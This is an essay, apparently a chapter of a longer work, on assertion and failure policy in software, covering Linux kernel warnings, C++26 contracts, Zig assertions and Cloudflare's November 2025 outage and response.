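In C, the person who compiles the program decides whether to disable all its assertions together, perhaps years after they were written and without having read them. In Rust, the programmer who writes a check, and so knows what it does, decides whether it can be disabled. C programmers can do the same with their own macros. Cross pointed out that the illumos operating system has an `ASSERT` that is left out of ordinary builds and a `VERIFY` that always runs.

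The programmer can still guess wrong. A fast `assert!` may end up in a loop that runs a billion times, and then someone has to measure the program and change it. The choice between the two macros also doesn't account for *S*. Rust's `assert!` is live, but when it fails it halts its task and often the whole program, and some fast checks guard against errors too minor to justify that.

The developers of rust-analyzer, a tool that analyses Rust code as programmers type, borrowed SQLite's solution. Their library has macros called `always!` and `never!`, which stdx's *Module assert* recommends when ending the program would be worse than continuing. The documentation gives the example of a database that detects, partway through a transaction, that its internal data no longer makes sense. A debug build stops so that a developer can find the bug, while a release build rejects that one transaction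 and keeps serving everyone else.

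## Alternatives to stopping: the Linux kernel, C++26 and Zig

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. A failed assertion that stops a browser costs the user only the browser, but one that stops the kernel also stops every program on the machine. The developers of the Linux kernel, which runs most servers and every Android phone, therefore follow much the same policy as rust-analyzer's developers. Their code should report a condition that was supposed to be impossible, recover if it can, and keep running.

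### BUG_ON and WARN_ON in the Linux kernel

Kernel programmers have two main kinds of run-time assertion, `BUG_ON` and `WARN_ON`. Both take a condition that should never be true, so they read the opposite way round from C's `assert`. If the bank's `save` routine were part of the kernel, its author could check the balance in either of these ways:

```c
BUG_ON(amount > a->current);               /* stop */

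if (WARN_ON_ONCE(amount > a->current))     /* report, then recover */
        return -EINVAL;                    /* "invalid argument" */
```

`BUG_ON` tries to kill the running task, and on some machines it halts everything. The general-purpose definition in Linux 5.8 prints the file, line and function, then calls `panic`, which halts the system. `WARN_ON_ONCE` writes a warning to the kernel's log and returns the result of the test, so the `if` statement can return an error before any money moves. The standing order for 900 fails, but the balances don't change and the machine keeps running.

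The "once" applies only to the message. The test still runs every time, so a second bad order fails the test just as the first did. The message is printed only once because a warning that appears at all tends to appear many times, and *Linux kernel coding style*, part of the kernel documentation, warns that repeated messages can fill the log and even slow the system.

Even killing a single task turned out to be dangerous inside a kernel. A task that updates a disk first takes a lock, so that no other task changes the same data halfway through. If `BUG_ON` kills the task while it holds the lock, nothing releases the lock, and every other task that needs the data waits forever. The Linux kernel documentation's *Deprecated Interfaces, Language Features, Attributes, and Conventions* says that `BUG` very commonly destabilises or breaks the system, which can prevent developers from getting a usable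 crash report. Preserving that evidence is the usual reason for failing fast.

The coding style therefore forbids new uses of `BUG` and its variants, except for major internal corruption that leaves no way to continue. It tells programmers to use a warning instead, with recovery code where possible, and explicitly rejects "I'm too lazy to do error handling" as an excuse. The only hard check it encourages is `BUILD_BUG_ON`, which tests a condition during compilation and has no effect on the running kernel.

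A programmer must not use a warning for anything that an ordinary program can easily trigger, and the document adds that warnings "are not pre- or post-condition asserts". Meyer's preconditions would seem to suit a warning, since they too should never fail, so the document presumably means checks on arguments from outside the kernel, where a failure indicates bad input rather than a bug.

### Whose machine is it?

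In August 2022, kernel developers discussed adding these rules to the coding style. One supported a new macro, `PANIC_ON`, arguing that the name would make programmers think before using it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over it, refused outright in *[PATCH RFC 1/2] coding-style.rst* (2022).

Torvalds reasoned that the person who writes a check doesn't know how much harm a halt will do. A company with a million machines can take one offline at any sign of trouble, and it has staff to read the logs. He could think of no situation in which it was appropriate to kill a laptop or phone that was someone's only machine. He wrote that the decision to halt is "fundamentally not about the code" and belongs to whoever maintains the machine.

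The same check in the same kernel has a different *S* in the inequality *c* < *p*(*L* − *S*) for each owner. Hoare faced the same uncertainty with the Elliott compiler and made programs stop, while Torvalds chose to keep the kernel running. Both defaults make sense, since a stop lost an Elliott customer one calculation but may lose a laptop user everything they have open.

The kernel can still stop the machine in more places than Torvalds's first message suggests. Another developer, John Hubbard, counted about 1,000 remaining calls to `panic`. Torvalds replied that the developers had evidently never finished removing them, and suspected they had decided that the kernel might as well panic if something failed during start-up. A machine that runs out of memory while starting up has no open documents to lose and can't do anything useful.

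### panic_on_warn, and the case for halting anyway

An owner who wants the machine to halt can turn on the `panic_on_warn` setting, which makes the kernel panic whenever a warning fires. The same line of code can therefore write a log entry on a laptop with the setting off and halt a data-centre server with it on.

This makes the programmer's job harder, because a careless warning can now crash somebody's server. The coding style says programmers should still use warnings where they make sense, because anyone who enables the setting has asked for the crash and must be ready for it. In April 2024, *[PATCH] Documentation* proposed that the coding style stop encouraging warnings, because some owners have the setting on. The official page still has the old advice.

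The strongest reason to halt is security. When a condition that "can't happen" occurs in the kernel, an attacker may be corrupting the kernel's memory to take control of it, and with it the whole machine. Halting ends that attempt, while logging a warning and continuing gives the attacker time to finish.

Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* reports a related complaint from a developer named Alexander. Production systems usually have `panic_on_warn` off because it brings down the whole machine. But many Linux distributions let ordinary users read the kernel log, and attackers use details in the warnings to build their exploits. Alexander proposed that the kernel stop only the task that triggered the warning, which would shut out some attackers while the rest of the system kept running. This could bring back the trouble with locks, depending on when the kernel stops the task. Also, the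 task that runs into corrupted memory is not always the one that corrupted it.

Halting also creates a security problem, because anyone who can trigger a warning can shut the machine down. The company Torvalds describes, with 999,999 other machines, is safe only if they don't all fail together. They probably run the same kernel, so one bad network packet sent to all of them could halt them all, much as one number shut down both of Ariane's inertial units.

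### C++26: four responses to one broken contract

The owner of a Linux machine can set the kernel to halt on a warning, but the setting doesn't remove the test or its recovery code. Contracts in C++26, the next version of the C++ standard, leave more to the person who compiles the program, including whether the test runs.

C++26 contracts use three new keywords: `pre`, `post` and `contract_assert`. `pre` and `post` go in a function's declaration, where callers can read them, as in Eiffel. `contract_assert` goes inside the function, like an ordinary assertion.

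```cpp
void save(accounts &a, long amount)
    pre(amount > 0 && amount <= a.current)
    post(a.current + a.savings == a.total)
{
    a.current -= amount;
    a.savings += amount;
}
```

Berne (2026), in *Assertion-Control Objects*, a set of slides by one of the feature's designers, explains that such a contract communicates only that its condition is expected to be true. What the program does about a false one is a separate choice among four *evaluation semantics*. Three of them test the condition, and two of those also call a *violation handler*, a function that can log the failure. Here is what each does when the standing order tries to move 900 from a balance of 500:

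| Semantic | Tests the condition | Calls the handler | What happens to the order | Current, savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | No | No | It goes through | −400, 900 |
| observe | Yes | Yes | It goes through, with a log entry | −400, 900 |
| enforce | Yes | Yes | The program ends after the handler returns | 500, 0 |
| quick-enforce | Yes | No | The program ends at once | 500, 0 |

Under *enforce*, the handler can also throw an exception instead of returning. The program then keeps running if a caller catches the exception and handles it, for instance by cancelling the standing order and telling the customer. think-cell's *Trip Report* explains that *quick-enforce* omits both the message and this chance of recovery to keep overhead very low.

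*Observe* resembles a Linux warning but protects the customer less. The kernel programmer put a `return` next to the warning, which prevented the bad transfer. A `pre` has no place for recovery code, so under *observe* the program logs the overdraft and then carries it out. *Observe* is more useful for adding contracts to an old program, because it can expose false contracts without stopping the program. Hoare's FORTRAN users might have kept his translator if it had logged errors and continued.

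None of the four semantics is "assume". Even when a program ignores a contract, the compiler doesn't get to rely on the condition.

The draft standard's clause *Evaluation [basic.contract.eval]* leaves the choice of semantic to the *implementation*, which in practice means the compiler and its settings. GCC 16.1, released in April 2026, has a flag for it. According to the C++ site wrocpp, this command compiles a program that logs violations and continues:

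```
g++ -std=c++26 -fcontracts -fcontract-evaluation-semantic=observed main.cpp
```

Without the last flag, GCC uses *enforce*. A team that turns contracts on and sets nothing else therefore ships with checks enabled, unlike a team that accepts CMake's defaults for `assert`.

### A check that somebody else can switch off

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the C++ standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on its drafts. Romania commented that programmers had no way to write a contract that always runs. *RO 2-056 6.11.2 [basic.contract.eval] Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable* (Neațu, Alexandrescu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some conditions matter so much that a program must never continue once they are false, but whoever compiles the program can choose *ignore*. Someone reading the code has to inspect the build settings to find out whether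 a contract is checked.

A careful programmer will then write the test twice, and the copies may not agree. Neațu and colleagues give an example in which the second test checks the wrong variable. The same mistake might look like this:

```cpp
int average(int total, int count)
    pre(count != 0)
{
    if (total == 0) std::abort();      // should be count == 0
    return total / count;
}
```

If the contract is ignored, this function still divides by zero when `count` is 0. It also ends the program whenever the total is 0, even though 0 is a valid total. Meyer forbade this kind of duplicate test.

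Large C++ projects had long since solved the problem themselves. Google's `CHECK` macro, Facebook's `XCHECK` and `RELEASE_ASSERT` in the browser engine WebKit all end the program when a check fails, in every build. Projects commonly pair such a macro with a second one for debugging only.

The trouble gets worse when teams compile parts of one program under different settings. Suppose the bank's payments team compiles its code with *enforce*, and the team that prints statements uses *ignore*. Both include `save` from a shared header file, so the compiler produces two copies of it, one with the check and one without. The linker, which joins the parts into a program, normally keeps one copy of such a function and discards the other as a duplicate. If it keeps the statements team's copy, payments run without the check the payments team asked for.

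The draft standard permits this, since a contract's semantic can differ from one evaluation to the next. The payments team couldn't discover the problem by reading its own code or compiler flags. A company can use one setting throughout if it compiles everything itself, but not if it buys ready-compiled libraries.

Other critics wanted to delay the feature or drop it. Neațu (2026), in *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, suggested moving contracts to C++29 or to a separate document, so that programmers could gain experience with them first. Neațu counts more than 20 comments on contracts from national bodies and worries that the semantics will be hard to teach. He also lists papers by other objectors, including one titled "Contracts make C++ less safe – full stop!" Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, co-wrote another, "Contract concerns".

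The designers accepted part of the criticism. Berne (2025), in *Controlling Contract-Assertion Properties*, defended the flexibility of contracts but agreed that many important uses need more control in the source code, and proposed labels that a programmer could attach to a contract. These labels were meant for a later standard, so the dispute was partly about timing. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done!*, answered the charge of haste by saying that the committee had discussed the objections in depth at successive meetings and still wanted contracts. In February 2025 it had voted 100 to 14 to add them, and in March 2026 it voted 114 to 12 to finish C++26 with contracts included.

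### The failed ballot

The national bodies then voted on the finished draft and did not approve it. DIN's *Programming languages* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, gives 23 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that every earlier C++ ballot had been unanimous and that the result surprised nearly everyone. Five national bodies that had never objected to contracts before voted against the whole standard because of them.

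When ADSP: The Podcast released *Episode 312* (2026), "The C++26 Contracts Fiasco", in November, the papers already in circulation included a plea not to remove contracts. Dargo (2026) writes in *Trip report* that Guy Davidson, the committee's convener, later told a conference in Berlin how close C++26 had come to being cancelled.

The committee met in Brazil in November, spent most of six days on the objections, and kept contracts. It also adopted a label for contracts that must always run:

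```cpp
void save(accounts &a, long amount)
    pre<std::contracts::controls::enforced>(amount > 0 && amount <= a.current);
```

On 21 November the committee approved the revised draft by 111 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The national bodies still have to vote on it a second time, so as of early December 2026 C++26 is technically complete but not yet an approved standard.

The label resolves Romania's objection and fixes the bank's payments code. Both copies of `save` now contain the test, so it no longer matters which one the linker keeps. A C++ programmer can decide for each check whether it always runs, as a Rust programmer does by choosing between `assert!` and `debug_assert!`.

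But the label also lets the person who wrote the check, rather than the person who builds the program, decide that it is always enforced, and Torvalds's argument applies to the person who wrote it. The author of a general-purpose library can't know whether it will run in a video game or a pacemaker. An always-enforced contract is easiest to justify when continuing would be bad in almost any program, for example because it would write outside an array.

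### Zig: turning assertions into assumptions

Zig is a programming language for the kind of work that programmers have traditionally done in C. Its standard `assert` is an ordinary function of one line:

```zig
pub fn assert(ok: bool) void {
    if (!ok) unreachable;
}
```

In Zig, the keyword `unreachable` marks code that the program should never reach, and the build mode determines what happens if it does. In the checked modes, Debug and ReleaseSafe, the program panics, which normally ends it with an error message. In the unchecked modes, ReleaseFast and ReleaseSmall, the compiler assumes that the program never gets there, and so assumes that every assertion holds. A programmer can choose a different mode for each library and switch the checks on or off for a single block of code.

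In an unchecked build, the compiler can delete later safeguards, like the overdraft alarm in the first section. Here the author of `save` follows McConnell's advice to assert a condition and then handle its failure anyway:

```zig
fn save(a: *Accounts, amount: i64) bool {
    assert(amount > 0 and amount <= a.current);
    if (amount <= 0 or amount > a.current) return false;   // refuse the order

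    a.current -= amount;
    a.savings += amount;
    return true;
}
```

In a checked build, the order for 900 stops the program at the assertion. In ReleaseFast, the compiler may delete the `if` as redundant, in which case neither test remains and the order goes through. The equivalent C program with NDEBUG defined would lose the assertion but keep the `if`, and would refuse the order.

In Zig, `assert` is a function, so the program evaluates its argument in every mode. A Zig programmer can therefore safely put `names.remove(null)` inside an assertion, which is the mistake in Sun's example. The drawback is that a slow condition can stay in the fast build, where the program computes the result without using it. Regehr suspected the same problem when his assumptions made Clang slower.

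### Loris Cro's case against ignoring assertions

Zig's standard `assert` does not offer C's usual treatment, which is to ignore assertions in release builds. In *You Must Fix Your Asserts*, the Zig programmer Loris Cro (2026) calls disabling assertions in production an "irredeemably bad practice", worse than either of the two options that Zig offers.

Cro argues that a team should keep an assertion running if it fears what its program will do when the assertion is false. If speed matters enough for the team to accept that risk, it should let the compiler use the assertion to produce faster code. A team that ignores its assertions gets neither benefit and, in Cro's view, thinks it is safer than it is.

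An ignored assertion leaves the program doing what its source code says, while a false assumption removes every limit on what the program may do. Cro thinks people exaggerate this difference, because once an assertion is false, the program is already outside its design, and attackers can exploit that without any undefined behaviour. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a form, and a badly written program passes them to its database.

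This shows that ignoring a false assertion can be as harmful as assuming it is true, but not that the two are equally harmful on average. In the Zig version of `save`, for example, one does more harm than the other. The speed gained by assuming assertions are true is also uncertain, since Cro himself says not every assertion makes a program faster.

Cro gives two well-known Zig programs as examples of sensible choices. TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, always keeps its assertions on. Ghostty, a terminal emulator (a window for typing commands), ships to Mac users as a ReleaseFast build. In the inequality, *L* is very large for a wrong balance in a bank's records and small for a garbled character on a screen.

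Ghostty's *L* is not always small, though, because a terminal displays text that other computers send, and some of it may come from an attacker. Cro points out that the only two relatively serious security flaws published for Ghostty so far let attackers run commands without corrupting memory. A sample of two is weak evidence that ReleaseFast is safe, but it supports his point that serious flaws can occur without undefined behaviour.

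Cro treats his own programs the same way. He publishes ReleaseFast builds of Zine, which generates personal websites. He plans to use ReleaseSafe for Awebo, a chat program that will hold personal data and be exposed to the internet, but he will compile some of its libraries, including SQLite, for speed.

Cro qualified his argument after others objected. A programmer known as matklad pointed out that some software has good engineering reasons not to crash. Cro accepted this but maintained that not crashing is a bad default. The day after publishing, he added a note agreeing that it makes sense for assertions to write to a log instead of stopping the program when crashing is worse than continuing and somebody will read the log. That is the Linux policy, so he objects only to assertions that the program never evaluates.

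Cro makes an exception for conditions that take a lot of computing to check, such as "the list is sorted". For these he recommends testing the build mode, so that the assertion runs only in Debug and is ignored in a release build, as in C. A compiler can do little with the information that a list is sorted, so ignoring the assertion is better than either checking it or letting the compiler assume it is true. SQLite's developers could make a similar defence, since they prove and test their thousands of assertions before ignoring them. Cro's argument works best against a team that switches off every assertion out of habit.

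### Two assertions, one of them false

Cro's most interesting argument is that a disabled assertion misleads the programmers who come later. His example has placeholder names, but the same structure fits a mail program that asks a server for new messages:

```zig
fn fetchMail(conn: *Connection) void {
    assert(conn.logged_in);         // first programmer
    assert(conn.encrypted);         // second programmer, a year later
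    conn.send(conn.password);       // second programmer
    conn.send("any new mail?");     // first programmer
}
```

The first programmer wrongly believes that the connection has always logged in by this point. After a network failure, the program reconnects and calls `fetchMail` before logging in again. No test covers a network failure, so the assertion passes in every test. For a year the bug is harmless, because the server refuses the request and the program tries again later.

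Then some servers start to require the password with every request, and a second programmer adds it. Logging in always turns on encryption, so the second programmer also asserts that a logged-in connection is encrypted. The reasoning is correct, but it depends on the first assertion, and after the next network failure the program sends the password unencrypted.

| First assertion in the release build | During the first year | After the second programmer's change |
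|---|---|---|
| Stop | The program crashes after a network failure, and the developers learn that the assertion is false | The second programmer works from corrected code |
| Report | The log records each failure | The same, if anybody read the log |
| Ignore | Nobody notices anything | The program sends the password unencrypted |
| Assume | Probably nobody notices anything | The program sends the password unencrypted, or does something else |

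The example supports Cro's point about ignored assertions. Programmers trust an assertion more than a comment because it has passed every test, but here no test covers the one situation that matters. The scenario is invented, and Cro names no real vulnerability that arose this way, but bugs that tests miss are common enough. Google's bounds checks, for example, kept finding bugs in production after running in its tests.

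The last row is a problem for Cro's ranking, however. Neither an assumed assertion nor an ignored one reports its own failure, so both mislead the second programmer equally badly. The argument is a good reason to prefer live assertions to both, but not to prefer assuming to ignoring.

A project can ship an unchecked build for speed and still avoid much of the danger if some of its users run a checked one. This happened by accident with gawk's Windows build. Ghostty's developers could do it deliberately by giving volunteers a ReleaseSafe version and fixing whatever makes assertions fail.

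## Cloudflare, November 2025: one bad file and two versions of a program

On 18 November 2025, two versions of a program at the internet company Cloudflare received the same faulty file. The newer version stopped and the older one kept running, so the outage was close to an experiment on how a program should respond to a condition its programmers had assumed would never occur.

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors. They deliver pages from a nearby city and block attacks and unwanted automated programs, or *bots*. Cloudflare estimates that about 20 percent of websites use it (Krebs on Security, 2025). Requests pass through a program called the *proxy*. In 2025 Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2, written in Rust.

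### From a database permission to a panic

One part of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score each request. Scores run from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a human), according to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*. Website owners can write rules that use the score, such as blocking every request that scores below 30.

The model evaluates a request by its traits, or *features*. Every five minutes, a database query produces a file listing these features, which Cloudflare sends to all its servers so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. Matthew Prince, the chief executive, explained what went wrong that day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025).

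At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed some permissions on the database. It held the feature table under two names, in a section called `default` that queries normally used and in another called `r0` that stored the underlying data. Before the change, the query could see only the columns in `default`. Afterwards it could see both sets, and nothing in the query told the database which to return:

```sql
SELECT name, type
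FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
      -- missing: AND database = 'default'
ORDER BY name;
```

The file now listed features more than once. The proxy reserved memory in advance for 200 features, which seemed generous because only about 60 were in use, but the new file contained more than 200. (Prince also describes the file as having doubled in size. Twice 60 is only 120, so `r0` presumably supplied several extra copies of some features.)

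FL2 did check the number of features. In simplified form, the code worked like this:

```rust
fn load(names: &[String]) -> Result<Features, LoadError> {
    if names.len() > 200 {
        return Err(LoadError::TooMany);
    }
    // ... otherwise fill the reserved memory and return Ok(features)
}

let features = load(&names).unwrap();
```

A Rust `Result` contains either a value or an error. Calling `unwrap()` on it returns the value, or panics if there is an error. FL2 panicked, and visitors got an error page.

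The last line in effect asserts that `load` succeeded. Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes the same comparison in *What Now?*. No build setting removes an `unwrap()`, so it behaves like Rust's `assert!` rather than `debug_assert!`. In *Using unwrap() in Rust is Okay*, the Rust programmer burntsushi treats every panic as a sign of a bug, either in the function that panicked or in its caller.

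An `unwrap()` gives a developer less information than C's `assert`, though. FL2's message showed only that `unwrap()` had been called on an error value, and did not include the file or the limit of 200. Rust also has `expect`, which works the same way but lets the developer add a message such as "at most 200 bot features", and burntsushi generally recommends it where the message would help.

### What the old proxy did with the same file

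The file also stopped FL from calculating bot scores, but FL returned no errors and gave every request a score of 0. Hackaday's *How One Uncaught Rust Exception Took Out Cloudflare* (2025) describes the problem as "apparently cleanly detected and handled" in FL, which is too favorable.

In Cloudflare's documentation, 0 means that the proxy has not computed a score, and Cloudflare warns that it doesn't show a request to be safe or human. But 0 is also less than 30. A rule that blocked every request below 30 now blocked everybody. For requests that depended on Bot Management, the results were:

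| Website | On FL2, which stopped | On FL, which carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Has no rule about bot scores | Visitors get an error page | Works normally |
| Blocks low scores | Visitors get an error page | Refuses real visitors as bots |

FL's mistake resembles that of the defensive square-root routine. FL turned a missing score into the lowest number on a scale where low means "bot". If it had substituted 99, the same websites would have admitted every bot. Website owners could have protected themselves by blocking only scores from 1 to 29, but only if they had known that 0 was a special case.

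FL was clearly better for a website with no rule about scores. If a website blocked low scores, real visitors couldn't get in with either version. FL's failure was probably harder to recognise, because FL2 showed the site's owner server errors, while on FL the owner saw a security rule that seemed to be catching a great many bots.

The comparison is limited because Cloudflare did not assign customers to the two proxies at random, and Prince's account omits how many customers were on each and how many real visitors FL turned away. Still, at 13:05, during the outage, Cloudflare's engineers chose to switch two of the company's own services to an earlier version of the proxy because the fault did less harm there.

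### Recoveries that misled the engineers

Prince's account gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' websites start returning errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Two internal services bypass the new proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | The team concentrates on restoring an earlier feature file |
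| 14:24 | Engineers stop the system from producing new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The team took about two hours to identify the feature file as the cause, partly because the network kept recovering. Engineers were applying the permission change gradually across a cluster of database machines. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine that already had the change, so with a third of the machines changed, about one file in three would be bad. Every five minutes, a new file could break the network or repair it. The monitoring company ThousandEyes found in its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) that a test of one service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Once all the machines had the change, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

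The failures came and went, which is unusual for an internal bug, so the engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page, which runs outside the company's network, went down at the same time. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that intermittent failures are generally much harder to diagnose than constant ones.

One argument for failing fast is that a crash helps developers find the bug. FL2 crashed right where it detected the bad file, and everybody noticed, yet finding the cause still took hours. An error message with the file's name and the number of features in the file might have saved much of that time.

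Cloudflare's debugging systems also slowed the network's responses. They automatically added details to each uncaught error, and there were so many errors that this used a lot of processor time. Linux programmers use `WARN_ON_ONCE` to avoid a similar problem.

Cloudflare changed the database gradually, which should have limited the damage but didn't. A commenter on *Robust Software Isn't About Error Handling*, a post about the outage, explains that a gradual change is only a test if whoever is making it learns of any failure and can stop. Here the database worked perfectly, and the failures occurred in a different system.

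### Was the file input or internal data?

The usual rule is that a program validates outside input and uses assertions to check facts about its own data. The feature file could count as outside input or as the program's own data. Cloudflare's own software wrote it, so an oversized file could only mean a bug at Cloudflare, and assertions are meant to catch bugs. But the proxy received the file over a network from another system, which the proxy's programmers did not control.

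burntsushi's examples lie on either side of this one. If a program can't open a file that the user named, that isn't a bug, and the program should return an ordinary error. If a search pattern typed into the source code is invalid, the programmer made a mistake, and a panic is appropriate. The search pattern can't change unless somebody edits and recompiles the program. The feature file changed every five minutes.

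That difference seems a better guide than who owns the data. In the bank program, the assertion in `save` depends on callers that the developers compile and test with it. FL2's assumption depended on database permissions, which somebody could change without touching the proxy or running its tests. In McConnell's terms, Cloudflare had put its barricade around the company when it needed one around each program. Prince reached a similar conclusion and promised that the company would treat configuration files it generated itself with the same suspicion as files from users.

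The programmer's choice was still understandable, because the file had always been a fixed size and the limit was more than three times what Cloudflare needed. Surfing Complexity urges readers to assume that the decision made sense at the time, because those who blame it on sloppiness will conclude that they would never make the same mistake.

Bertrand Meyer (2025) draws a different lesson in *CloudFlare outage*. He asks where the contracts were, and argues that developers using Eiffel would have written the limit as an invariant, monitored it and caught the violation, "Simple as that." But FL2 did catch the violation, and an Eiffel program with no `rescue` clause would have stopped too. His proposal for Ariane 5 had the same weakness.

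A contract would have been more useful in the program that wrote the file. Its postcondition could have required that no feature appear twice and that there be at most 200 features. When that check failed, the program would have stopped without sending out a new file, and the proxies would have kept using the old one. In the inequality *c* < *p*(*L* − *S*), *S* is very small for a check in that program and enormous for the same check in the proxy. The postcondition would also have caught duplicates that stayed below the limit, which the proxy's check could not. One participant in *Re-opening deprecating Option::unwrap and Result::unwrap*, a discussion among Rust developers, similarly objected that the fault lay upstream and that the `unwrap()` was merely the first emergency stop it reached.

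### Cloudbleed and the defence of crashing

Dominik Tornow, who writes as dtornow, used the outage to argue that programs should crash more. In his view, a failed assertion detects a failure that has already happened. The component is outside its specification, and nobody can predict what it will do next. Processes die and hardware breaks, so the surrounding system must be able to handle a crash at any moment anyway. Crashing therefore replaces an unknown condition with one the system should already be prepared for. On this view, FL2 was right to crash, and the fault lay in a system that couldn't recover.

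Tornow's contrasting case is Cloudbleed, an earlier Cloudflare failure in which the program kept running. Cloudflare (2017) traced it to code that read web pages in order to modify them. The code moved a pointer, `p`, through a page one character at a time until it reached `pe`, the position just after the end:

```c
if (++p == pe) goto end;     /* the check in the program */
if (++p >= pe) goto end;     /* a check that would have worked */
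```

Suppose the page occupies memory cells 100 to 113, so `pe` is 114. If the page broke off in the middle of a tag, such as `<script type=`, the pointer reached 114 and the program ran its error-handling code. That code should have moved the pointer back to 113, so the next step would bring it to 114 and end the loop. It didn't, so the next step brought it to 115. Since 115 is not equal to 114, the program kept reading whatever came next in memory and sent it to the visitor.

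The data that came next could be part of a request to a different website, including login cookies or a password. The leak could have lasted from 22 September 2016 to 18 February 2017, when a Google security researcher reported it. Cloudflare estimated that the bug had been triggered about 1.24 million times. Search engines had stored some of the leaked data, and Cloudflare found 770 addresses whose saved copies had to be removed.

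Tornow asks whether the reader would rather be offline for a few hours or have sensitive data exposed. For Cloudbleed, being offline is clearly better, because a leaked password can't be recalled. The comparison is less convincing for November 2025, because crashing and leaking were not the only options. FL2 had detected the problem before it stored anything. Storing the 201st feature beyond the reserved memory could have been as dangerous as Cloudbleed, but keeping the previous list would not have been.

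Cloudflare's repair in 2017 didn't crash the server either. The program now tested whether `p` was less than `pe` before reading each character. If not, it logged a critical error and stopped processing that page. This was a live assertion much like Elliott ALGOL's subscript check, but a failure ended the work on one request instead of the whole process.

Cloudbleed is also a small reason not to rely on crashes to reveal bugs. The bug leaked memory only when the last piece of the page was shorter than about four kilobytes, and it crashed the server software when the piece was longer. If real visitors triggered such crashes, they did not lead anyone at Cloudflare to the leak before Google reported it.

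### When every server crashes together

Brooker accepts much of Tornow's reasoning but argues that looking at one program isn't enough to decide whether it should crash. He asks whether failures are likely to happen on many machines at once, whether another part of the system can handle them, and whether the program can continue meaningfully.

When one server fails on its own, for instance because of a faulty memory chip, Brooker considers a crash the cleanest response, since an automatic system can replace the server. But servers that read the same bad file fail together, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did, and a replacement would read the file and crash too. In that case, Brooker would have the program reject the file and keep running.

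Carrying on isn't always safe. Brooker contrasts a configuration file with a database that copies its data to several machines by sending each one a series of updates. If one machine can't read an update that adds 100 to an account and skips it, that machine's balance stays wrong, as does every later calculation from it, so the machine should stop instead. A bot feature file completely replaces the previous one, so a server that skips one file matches the others again as soon as it accepts the next.

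*Robust Software Isn't About Error Handling* agrees with Tornow. It argues that because the list was longer than the space for it, an error handler in FL2 could have done nothing more useful than log the problem and fail, or return an error that looked nicer than a panic. This overlooks the option of going back to the previous file, which had worked five minutes earlier.

### Cloudflare's rule: stale, then open or closed

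Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published that December, identified two places where the proxy could have handled the fault. The code that read the file could have fallen back on safe values. Failing that, the rest of the proxy could have let traffic through when Bot Management stopped working.

By May 2026 the company had turned this into a general policy. Cloudflare calls the first step "fail stale", which means that a program given data it can't use keeps the last good version. If there isn't one, perhaps because a server has just started, the program follows a choice that engineers have made in advance for that product. It can *fail open*, which means allowing the action although the check gave no verdict, or *fail closed*, which means refusing it. For the feature file, the policy amounts to this:

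```
if the new file is valid:             use it
otherwise, if there is an old file:   report the fault and keep using the old file
otherwise:                            fail open, and pass traffic without bot scores
```

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* had already recommended rejecting implausible configuration data, continuing in the previous state, and alerting somebody. The alert matters because a server that keeps using an old file will miss new kinds of bot until somebody notices. Old data can also be dangerous, for example when the list of people allowed into a building still includes an employee who was dismissed weeks ago.

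Failing open suits Bot Management because most website owners would rather admit some bots than turn everybody away. The outage also showed the risk of failing open, because some customers did it by hand, redirecting visitors straight to their own servers. Attackers whom Cloudflare had blocked could see that it no longer protected those sites. Aaron Turner of the research firm IANS told Krebs on Security that one company that did this saw a huge increase in logged activity and was still working out how much of it was malicious.

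Cloudflare's login service, Access, is the opposite case. It checks people's identity before they can open a company's internal applications. During the outage, most people who tried to log in got an error page, and none of those failed attempts let anyone through. That was inconvenient, but letting everyone in unchecked would have been much worse.

FL's score of 0 closed websites that had a rule against low scores and left the others open. Passing traffic "without scoring" will have the same result if the missing score still reaches customers' rules as a 0, so Cloudflare has to trace the policy's effect on those rules. After a second, shorter outage on 5 December, Cloudflare (2025) wrote that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Torvalds would approve, since a website's owner knows best how much harm a wrong decision would do.

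### Banning `unwrap()`

Cloudflare also forbade its programmers to use `unwrap()` outside tests and `build.rs`, a script that runs while Rust compiles a program. The ban is part of the Codex, a set of engineering rules that AI code reviewers enforce. InfoQ (2026) reports that in 2026 these reviewers flagged almost 230,000 violations of the company's standards and withheld approval over nearly 16,000 of them, about 7 percent. The figures cover every rule, not just the `unwrap()` ban, and don't show how many of the objections were false alarms.

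Cloudflare believes the rules would have stopped the faulty code before release had they existed earlier. They would at least have made the programmer change that line, but a programmer can obey the ban by writing `expect("")`, as burntsushi warned, or by returning the error to a caller that doesn't handle it either. In both cases, visitors would still have seen an error page. Rust code can also panic without `unwrap()`, for instance when a subscript is out of range. Another Codex rule addresses Cloudflare's mistake more directly, by requiring a service to validate the state of the systems it depends on before processing.

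Tornow and Cloudflare disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both want the file checked in production, and neither wants the proxy to use a file that fails the check. Tornow concedes that most engineers would treat an oversized file as a validation error rather than a broken invariant, as Cloudflare now does. He blames the outage on the system's inability to recover, and most of Cloudflare's work went into improving recovery. Configuration changes now reach a small share of traffic first, and the system reverses them automatically if its measurements get worse.

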